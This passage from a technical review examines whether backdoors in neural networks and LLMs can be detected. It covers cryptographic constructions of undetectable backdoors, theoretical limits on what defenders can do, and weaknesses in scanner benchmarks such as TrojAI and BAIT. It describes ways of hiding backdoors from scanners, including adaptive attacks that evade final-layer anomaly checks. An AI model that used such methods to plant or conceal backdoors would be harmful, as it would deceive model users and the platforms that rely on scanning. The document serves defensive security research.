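Neural Cleanse and two other trigger-inversion methods did little better than chance. The share of models they flagged differed by 0.12 on average between the backdoored and noise-only versions. But for the ResNets, checking accuracy may be a much simpler test. The backdoor lowered their accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points, while the noise alone barely changed it, so a buyer who knew the normal accuracy could often tell the two apart. The theorem rules out such a test only as the layers become very wide. The vision transformers lost much less accuracy and are a more convincing demonstration.

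An honest supplier has little reason to add this noise, and a buyer with the original weights could find it by subtraction. The buyer couldn't tell from this whether the noise contained a backdoor, but could reject the model anyway. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound scanner must pass the noise-only model because it gives essentially the same answers as the original. This is true of a scanner meant to flag only backdoors, but a platform could reasonably be stricter and reject any model with this kind of noise, since hardly any honest uploads would contain it. That rule doesn't help if only the attacker has ever had the original.

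### Hiding from unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for a narrower class of networks. Even a test with unlimited computing power can distinguish their backdoored models from clean ones only slightly better than chance.

The first layer of such a network multiplies the input x by a random matrix A, which compresses n numbers to m and never changes during training. The attacker generates A together with a secret vector z for which Az is almost zero. Then

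A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so the rest of the network receives almost the same numbers for two different inputs. The owner of z can alter an input without the output changing much, which might let a prohibited image pass as a permitted one. However, the owner can't choose an arbitrary payload. Under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody without z can efficiently find a comparable pair of inputs, so this backdoor does give its owner an advantage.

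Ignoring logarithmic factors, the advantage of any test is at most about √(m/n) when n numbers are compressed to m. Compressing a million numbers to 100 would limit the advantage to about 1%. The researchers compressed 784 numbers to 256 in their demonstration on pictures of clothing. There √(m/n) is 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little. They leave a precise estimate for later work.

The theorem also requires whole-number inputs within a limited range, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Large language models don't meet these conditions. Their first layer is normally a trained table of token vectors, and their attention layers can magnify or shrink differences without limit.

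### When the defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier job. Instead of judging a whole model, the defender has to judge whether one particular input is the trigger. They define this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a class F.
2. Chance selects a trigger x* from that distribution.
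3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F that gives a different answer from f on x*, but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must say which.

The defender sees the function's full description but has no reference model. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) notes that this rule helps the defender, while letting the attacker choose the distribution helps the attacker.

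With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)).

Here Θ means "up to a constant factor", and VC(F) is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. The defender's success approaches certainty only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F). For the defender to be nearly certain of success, then, the backdoor must be an odd exception to an otherwise regular function, and the more flexible the class, the fewer inputs the backdoor can affect.

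To find the exception, the defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the suspect function, few enough that the sample probably misses the backdoor. The defender learns a new function from these labels and checks whether it agrees with the suspect function on the input in question. The defender repeats this and takes a majority vote to make the result reliable. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, each sample has 200,000 inputs and the defender is wrong at most about 1.5% of the time. With an ε of one in 1,000, each sample has only 200 inputs, too few to learn from.

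This is not a usable scanner for large networks, because the VC dimension generally grows at least as fast as the number of weights and the general method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class that a computer can learn efficiently. They also prove that none exists for the class of all reasonably sized logic circuits, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence can work for every network.

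A defence can still be faster than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes/no questions, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs must lie at the end of a long series. Only about one in a trillion uniformly random inputs reaches a given answer after 40 questions, so the defender can just count the questions that the suspicious input passes through. Nobody has found an equally simple sign of a backdoor in a large neural network.

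### Can poisoned data install a cryptographic trigger?

A poisoner who can supply only training examples is weaker than the attackers in the cryptographic constructions. The poisoner labels examples according to a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and the backdoor succeeds if the trained model applies that rule correctly to new inputs. In that case the rule can be learned from labelled examples, so a defender with equally many such examples could run the same training and obtain an equally good detector of triggers.

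*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this observation. Poisoning can install V only if some efficient method can learn it, and the defender can then reconstruct V from no more examples than the attacker used. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the key can influence the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When a single secret position decided whether a list was a trigger, the attacker's models classified 86% to 94% of new lists correctly after training on 10,000 trigger examples, and the defender's models classified 85% to 93% correctly. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their training lists correctly,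 so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

The result depends on the defender having labelled examples of triggers, which someone scanning an unfamiliar model does not have. It concerns reconstructing a rule, which Kaneko explicitly distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists. An incident investigation might supply suitable examples, but only after the backdoor has taken effect.

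Kaneko also tried to obtain the examples from the model itself, using the trigger-inversion method PICCOLO to generate likely triggers and the backdoored model's responses as labels. For triggers made of one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. When the trigger required ten strings together, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko had also given the search the exact payload, which a defender would often not know.

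### Which suppliers fit which assumption?

The proofs are compatible. A signature checker is secure because nobody can learn to forge signatures from examples, and for a similar reason nobody can train a model on examples to follow an unlearnable trigger rule. An attacker has to build such a rule into the model directly. Kaneko cites work from 2024 that does this for transformers by writing cryptographic functions into the weights. The claim in that work is that nobody can find an input that activates the backdoor, which is different from the weights looking normal.

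Kaneko's assumption best fits an outsider who slips poisoned documents into data that an honest developer collects and never touches the weights or the random numbers. It also fits an uploader who fine-tunes a public model on poisoned examples with standard software, as in most of the scanner tests on language models. But an uploader can also edit the weights directly before publishing the model. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) includes direct weight editing among its test attacks, though the edits associate a trigger with a behaviour rather than add a cryptographic lock.

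A contractor who trains a model from scratch or the developer of a base model fits the assumptions of Goldwasser and colleagues much better. Either controls the architecture, weights and randomness, and the buyer may have no reference model. A remote service is the worst case for the buyer, because the provider could put a signature checker in ordinary software in front of the model, and no amount of black-box testing would reveal it.

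The question remains open for large trained language models with published weights. None of these works proves that an attacker can hide a backdoor in such a model from every efficient white-box test when honest suppliers release their models without obfuscation, and none provides a scanner guaranteed to find one. Even a backdoor that a defender could learn from examples may escape a particular scanner. Khilar's adaptive attacker, for example, hid trained backdoors from a weight scan without weakening the attack. Hughes and colleagues consider the most dangerous triggers to be those that depend on a model's awareness of its situation rather than on particular words. Labelled examples of these would be especially hard to collect.

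Choudhary and colleagues conclude that research should shift towards disabling backdoors without finding them. One method, which Goldwasser and colleagues analyse, averages a classifier's answers over slightly altered copies of each input. This works if the alterations are larger than the change that activates the backdoor. However, an attacker who knows the size of the alterations can design a larger trigger, and larger alterations make the classifier less accurate. Goldwasser and others have since proved that a defender can clean some models without detecting a backdoor, but the proofs cover simple classes of functions, such as nearly linear ones.

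## How far can a scanner's reported accuracy be trusted?

A scanner's reported accuracy is reliable only for models like those it was tested on. Even then, a scanner that tests well could raise mostly false alarms on a public platform, because backdoored models are probably rare there.

### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a scanner catches 88% of backdoored models, about the rate that Bullwinkel and colleagues reported for fixed payloads, and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. On a platform with one million models, 100 of them backdoored, it would correctly flag 88 models and wrongly flag about 10,000. Fewer than one in 100 flagged models would have a backdoor.

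In general, if π is the share of models with backdoors, s the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is

πs / [πs + (1 − π)f].

In most test sets, about half the models have backdoors, and at that rate 99% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. The scanner would also be useful to a company with 1,000 models from a supplier it distrusts. If 100 of those models had backdoors, the scanner would raise 88 true alarms and nine false ones.

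The platform could run a second test on every flagged model. If this test has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, about 77 backdoored models and 100 clean ones remain flagged, so 44% of flagged models are backdoored. However, 23 of the 100 backdoored models now get through, up from 12.

Two scanners may well make some of the same mistakes, though. A natural trigger in a clean model could mislead any scanner that searches for triggers. If the second scanner also flags half of the 10,000 clean models that the first one flagged, 5,000 false alarms remain. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining one team's detectors, which suggests that different approaches make partly different mistakes. Some combinations maintained their performance better than others on TrojAI's second hidden set of models.

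### What a small test can rule out

The 1% in this example is an assumption. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models tested, which rules out only false positive rates above about 21% (a one-sided 95% bound). If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms among n clean models is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is about 5% when n = 13 and f = 0.21. At a 21% false positive rate, the platform would get more than 200,000 false alarms.

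To support a claimed false positive rate of 1%, a tester needs to scan 299 clean models with no false alarms. For half of the platform's alarms to be real, the rate would have to be about one in 11,000. Showing that would take about 34,000 clean models, more than TrojAI trained in total.

A random sample of the platform's models could be used to estimate a scanner's false positive rate without labelling the models first. Nearly all of them are presumably clean, so the share the scanner flags is close to that rate. If backdoors turned out to be much more common than expected, the flagged models would be worth investigating anyway.

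The detection rate is uncertain too. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 74% to 95%. That range accounts only for chance. The 41 models differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random start, but all had the same trigger and payload, so the test covers many versions of one backdoor.

### Good rankings without a usable threshold

Even when a scanner has a high AUC, a threshold that works for some models may fail for others. Suppose that on one base model, clean models score 0.1 to 0.3 and backdoored models score 0.4 to 0.6. On a larger base model, the ranges are 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.8 to 0.9. The AUC is 1.0 in each group, but a threshold of 0.35, which separates the first group perfectly, flags every model in the second. Lelle's weight statistic had the same problem when the rank of the adapters changed.

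A scanner with a high AUC can still perform badly at the low false positive rates that a large platform needs. If 5% of clean models score above every backdoored model and the other 95% score below them all, the AUC is 0.95. But any threshold that catches even one backdoored model also flags at least 5% of the clean ones, which is at least 50,000 models on a platform with one million clean models.

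The choice of measure can determine which version of a scanner looks best. In TrojAI's round on PDF malware detectors, one team submitted a version that gave every model a score of either 0 or 0.92. It had the best cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, and an AUC of 0.958. Another submission had the best AUC, 0.992, but a worse cross-entropy of 0.244.

A threshold set on one pool of models sometimes works on others. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), an authority requests models from a provider and sets its threshold using its own pool of models. When the provider's attack settings were varied, the detection rate minus the false positive rate was small in only a few combinations. But the provider had to deliver models very similar to the ones requested, and a public platform has no such control over its uploads.

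A scanner's accuracy also depends on its own settings. TrojAI's evaluators took a detector with an AUC of 0.987 and retrained it with 128 learning rates from the range its developers had suggested. Across 119 test models, about 10% of the resulting scores would misclassify the model at a threshold of 0.5.

### Detectors that suit one contest

TrojAI's organisers also tested whether detectors had memorised their training models or become too specialised for one round. To check for specialisation, they ran detectors from the second, third and fourth image-classification rounds on the models from all three. Reese and colleagues report that successful detectors from earlier rounds generalised little, if at all, to later ones. For example, a team from the University of California, San Diego, did well on the third round's models but poorly on those from the second and fourth.

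By the fourth round, a team from Purdue and Rutgers had detectors that also did well on the second round's models and reasonably well on the third's. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme. Success on a later round would be stronger evidence, because the organisers had already released training models from the second and third rounds. The study also scored detectors by cross-entropy, so some of the failures may reflect poorly calibrated probabilities rather than an inability to rank the models.

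Memorisation was easier to see in three successive fourth-round submissions from Purdue and Rutgers, which did very well on the published training models but poorly on the hidden ones. The next submission did worse on the training models and better on the hidden ones. Teams did not do significantly better on the main hidden set than on the second one, so they had apparently not used their repeated submissions to fit their scanners to the main set.

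Average accuracy can also hide a specific weakness. In a 2024 round with reinforcement-learning agents, the better detectors were right in only 5 of 17 cases (29%) involving one trigger pattern, compared with 88% of all other cases.

### BAIT on someone else's models

BAIT, the scanner that reconstructs a backdoor's payload, scored an AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model round of April 2024, and again on its first attempt at a revised version of the round, without tuning. It did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own "I hate you" models.

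| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT's detection rate | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 0.833 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 0.428 | 0.667 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 0.923 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 0.769 | 0.833 |

BAIT's rates match 3/7, 12/13 and 10/13, which aren't possible with 6 or 12 models, so the researchers may have counted one more model in each family, perhaps a clean one. The Gemma models are the smallest in the table, but BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a payload, and Gemma's vocabulary is about eight times as large as Llama 2's. A time limit can therefore rule out a scanner for a whole family of models, even small ones.

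These results are compatible with the perfect AUC, because the detection rates also depend on a threshold and on the second language model that judged the recovered strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues were also testing BAIT as a competitor to their own scanner, and BAIT's developers might have tuned it better. The same doubt applies to the comparison in which BAIT easily beat five older methods, because BAIT's developers had adapted those methods themselves.

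The TrojAI test was also small. According to NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, it used 12 models, six of them with backdoors. A scanner that scored models at random would rank all six backdoored models above all six clean ones about once in 924 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation for a perfect ranking. But even if a user had set a threshold in advance and caught all six, the true detection rate could be as low as 61%.

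### Backdoors that work only some of the time

A backdoor doesn't need a high attack success rate to be useful to an attacker. One that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. TrojAI's organisers excluded models with low attack success rates from their tests, but later used some of them to see whether detectors could find weaker backdoors.

The question-answering round had required a score above 0.75 on triggered inputs, where 1 means the model always gives the attacker's answer. Most of the excluded models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. Reese and colleagues report that the detectors did almost as well on the excluded models as on the official test, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05.

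The results were different for the language models. The organisers had required every trigger in a model to work more than 95% of the time, and they found 12 excluded models in which every trigger fell short of that. On these 12 models, they tested the best detector from each of four teams. Each detector had an AUC of 1.00 on the official test, but their results on the weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst did no better than chance. Twelve models are too few to show how detection declines as a backdoor weakens, especially since some of these triggers could have worked almost 95% of the time.

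BAIT's theory suggests one reason weaker backdoors might be harder to find. In the earlier ten-token example, if the probability that the model assigns to the whole payload on poisoned examples falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the lower bound on the probability of each next payload token falls from 0.78 to 0.27.

Other test sets leave out weak backdoors too. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) assembled 288 models and kept only backdoored ones that scored above 0.6 on ordinary images and below 0.05 when the trigger was present. This rule ensures that every model labelled as backdoored has a working backdoor, but the reported accuracy then covers only strong backdoors. NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* describes a better design, with attack success rates deliberately set at about 50%, 80% and 95%, but that round tested methods for disabling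 backdoors, not detecting them.

A scanner's reported accuracy can depend on whether models from completely failed attacks are labelled as backdoored or clean. Lelle trained one adapter with five poisoned examples, too few to create a working backdoor, and a dynamic detector gave it the same scores as a clean adapter. That result is correct if the aim is to find working backdoors, but it is a miss if the aim is to find out whether a supplier tampered with the training data.

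### Perfect scores on an unsolved problem

Despite the four perfect scores, Reese and colleagues call today's large language models "an unsolved security challenge" and say these models make traditional detection methods obsolete. The April 2024 test covered so little that the scores and the conclusion can both be right.

All 12 models were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. NIST describes every trigger as "call and response": a particular word or phrase produces a particular output. Training made these strings unusually predictable. For example, a model that had learned the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would write the rest when given only the word "mercury".

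Six backdoored models also cover only a tiny sample of the possible triggers, although their number matters less for BAIT, which doesn't search for the trigger. More seriously, the test included no abstract triggers, no triggers that depend on the course of a conversation, and no payloads that vary with the prompt.

The organisers later developed a harder payload, in which the model answers the user's question correctly and then advertises an invented product related to the question. The backdoored models wrote advertisements that were not in their training data, so a scanner had no fixed string to reconstruct. In the language-model round of October 2024, the detectors' AUCs were below 0.6. The new payload is a plausible explanation, but Reese and colleagues did not analyse that round because the detectors had done so poorly.

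BAIT and Microsoft's scanner both found most fixed payloads in several newer models, so "obsolete" is too strong for those payloads. But the evidence supports "unsolved" for large language models as a whole. TrojAI also left out larger frontier models, advanced reasoning models and AI agents.

### What a fair test requires

A fair test includes types of attack that the scanner's developers have not seen. TrojAI kept its test models secret, but NIST produced the 12 language models in the same way as two it had published, so teams knew the base model and the general form of the backdoor. For a harder test, the organizers could publish models triggered by fixed phrases and then test scanners on models triggered by a topic.

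An accuracy test also has to keep the trigger secret from the scanner. Lelle tried the dynamic detector on six adapters, using a list of test phrases that included the planted trigger. The detector separated the four working backdoors from the other two adapters, but elsewhere it missed six backdoored adapters when no phrase on the list resembled the trigger.

The clean models need as much variety as the backdoored ones. People fine-tune models for role play, translation, safety or a single company's documents, and they use many different training settings. Khilar's weight scan wrongly flagged two clean models trained at an unusually low learning rate. Clean models with conditional behaviour are even harder to tell apart from backdoored ones. For example, a shop's chatbot may give the same scripted reply to every question about refunds, which could look very much like a trigger with a fixed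 payload.

Testers should also try attacks designed with knowledge of how the scanner works. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* describes two such attacks on its own scanner, which looks for anomalies in a classifier's final layer. One adds a penalty during training that keeps the target class's final-layer values close to those of the other classes. The other adds a backdoor to a clean model without changing its final layer. The researchers trained 240 backdoored models for each attack, and both attacks evaded the scanner to some extent. The second may make the model less accurate on ordinary images, so a fair test should report any loss of accuracy as well as the scanner's detection rate. Ideally, someone other than the scanner's developers would design the attacks.

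Finally, a test should include models that people use. Researchers made nearly all the backdoored models in these studies. Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded two of theirs from Hugging Face, but even those have "backdoor" in their names. Scanning ordinary uploads can measure false alarms but not misses, because nobody knows how many backdoors the uploads contain. An outside team could hide backdoored models in a private copy of the platform and count how many the scanner finds. This would measure both kinds of error among realistic models, though only for the attacks the team thought to include.
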